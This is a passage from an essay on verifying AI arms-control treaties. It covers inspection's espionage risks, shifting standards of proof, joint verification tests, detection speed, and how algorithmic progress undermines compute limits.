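Human inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the side doing the monitoring would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection. If the necessary access reveals nothing else of military use, a deal is possible, however tempting it would be to cheat. But if any access that gives more than a 40 per cent chance of detection reveals too much, no deal can satisfy both sides.

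They find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they would have shown how weak Britain's own forces were. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because Saddam feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The Americans saw his obstruction as more evidence of hidden weapons.

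In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can miss cheating but cannot raise a false alarm. Adding false alarms would probably make the problem worse, because each would lead to a demand for another intrusive visit.

AI data centres are easy to count because they are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and a military agency on the same day. Daley points out that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Theft is also a worry, because a trained model is a file, and a rival who copied it would get much of the value of the training without doing the training.

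The proposed remedy is to disclose as little as possible. Inspectors could have a declared piece of work rerun in a secure data centre that released only "matches" or "does not match". Daley wants systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, without trusting their promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six small verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that this could work for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

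A long series of even very narrow answers might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the answers until it had better AI to analyse them. Narrow disclosure therefore makes the trade-off less severe but does not remove it. It also does not help detect hidden sites, since a state can only limit what inspectors see at sites it has declared.

### Opponents can keep raising the standard of proof

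As in the test-ban talks, someone has to decide how much remaining suspicion is acceptable. With a 50 per cent yearly chance of detecting cheating, a government that starts at 30 per cent suspicion gets below 10 per cent after two clean years. If critics persuade it to insist on less than 1 per cent, it needs six clean years in total, and if they persuade it to insist on certainty, no number of clean years will be enough.

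Daley describes how this can become a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use the resulting uncertainty about compliance to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the first state fear espionage even more. Better technology does not necessarily help, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from the same data. Daley concludes that a stronger monitoring system can leave less room for agreement.

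Some people demanding more proof will have found real weaknesses in the verification system, and others will want to kill the treaty. As with the critics of SALT II, it helps to ask them in advance how large a violation the system would have to detect, how reliably and how fast, to satisfy them.

Daley proposes that the two sides test the technology together before they negotiate a treaty. Under rules agreed beforehand, one team would try to hide violations and another would try to find them. The results would show how much information each method leaked and how many violations it detected. This could help persuade the sceptic who thinks inspectors find only one violation in ten. If they found 12 out of 20 staged violations, 10 per cent would no longer be a reasonable estimate for violations of that kind. The test would provide weaker evidence about tricks that the hiding team had not thought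 of.

Joint technical work has improved verification before. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and a joint experiment in 1988 corrected the formula the United States used to estimate the size of Soviet tests. AI changes too quickly for two decades of preparation, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, with companies and independent scientists taking part. This seems the most practical of the remedies, because neither government would have to accept a limit before testing began.

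The tests would also have to measure how quickly the system detects a violation. Daley says that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied gives "information, not a warning". Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a data centre with 10,000 chips could break the treaty in three days, whereas the United States had to bargain for months to get its visitors into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. A right of challenge would therefore have to work within hours at large sites, or monitoring would have to continue while the chips are running. Daley also wants graduated penalties, starting with measures like extra inspections. Acting quickly on a false alarm would then do less harm.

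### When the same compute can do more

A limit on compute only indirectly limits what AI can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, so a state could obey the limit and still end up with the kind of AI the treaty was supposed to prevent. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

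How soon this matters depends on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a dangerous model halves every year. A project that needed 10,000 chips when the treaty was signed would need 1,250 three years later. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,250.

The treaty could let a technical body lower the limit as methods improve. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors expect inspection rules for AI to need continuous revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997. But each reduction brings more companies and buildings under the treaty, makes violations harder to detect, and gives opponents a new chance to reopen the treaty. Agreeing at the start on how to revise the limit, before either side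 knows whom the next change will hurt, would probably avoid some of these disputes.

Another option is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, and software that checks research code for forbidden work. Some have good precedents outside AI. For example, the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher says that some mechanisms are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable.

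Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, about half of which took less than the computing power of eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably detect that amount. Larger experiments are easier to spot, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers could not do everything in secret. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because people tend to obey the law. This guess would be less reassuring if the researchers worked for a government that wanted the research done. AI systems may also take over much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than human experts.

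Algorithmic progress can also cause false alarms. Suppose a company in one country releases a model far better than its declared compute should allow. It may have found a better method or used a hidden cluster. One of Scher's 28 mechanisms is to look for this kind of unexplained improvement, but an honest breakthrough would trigger it too. The company could clear itself by explaining its method to inspectors, though this would reveal its most valuable secret to them.
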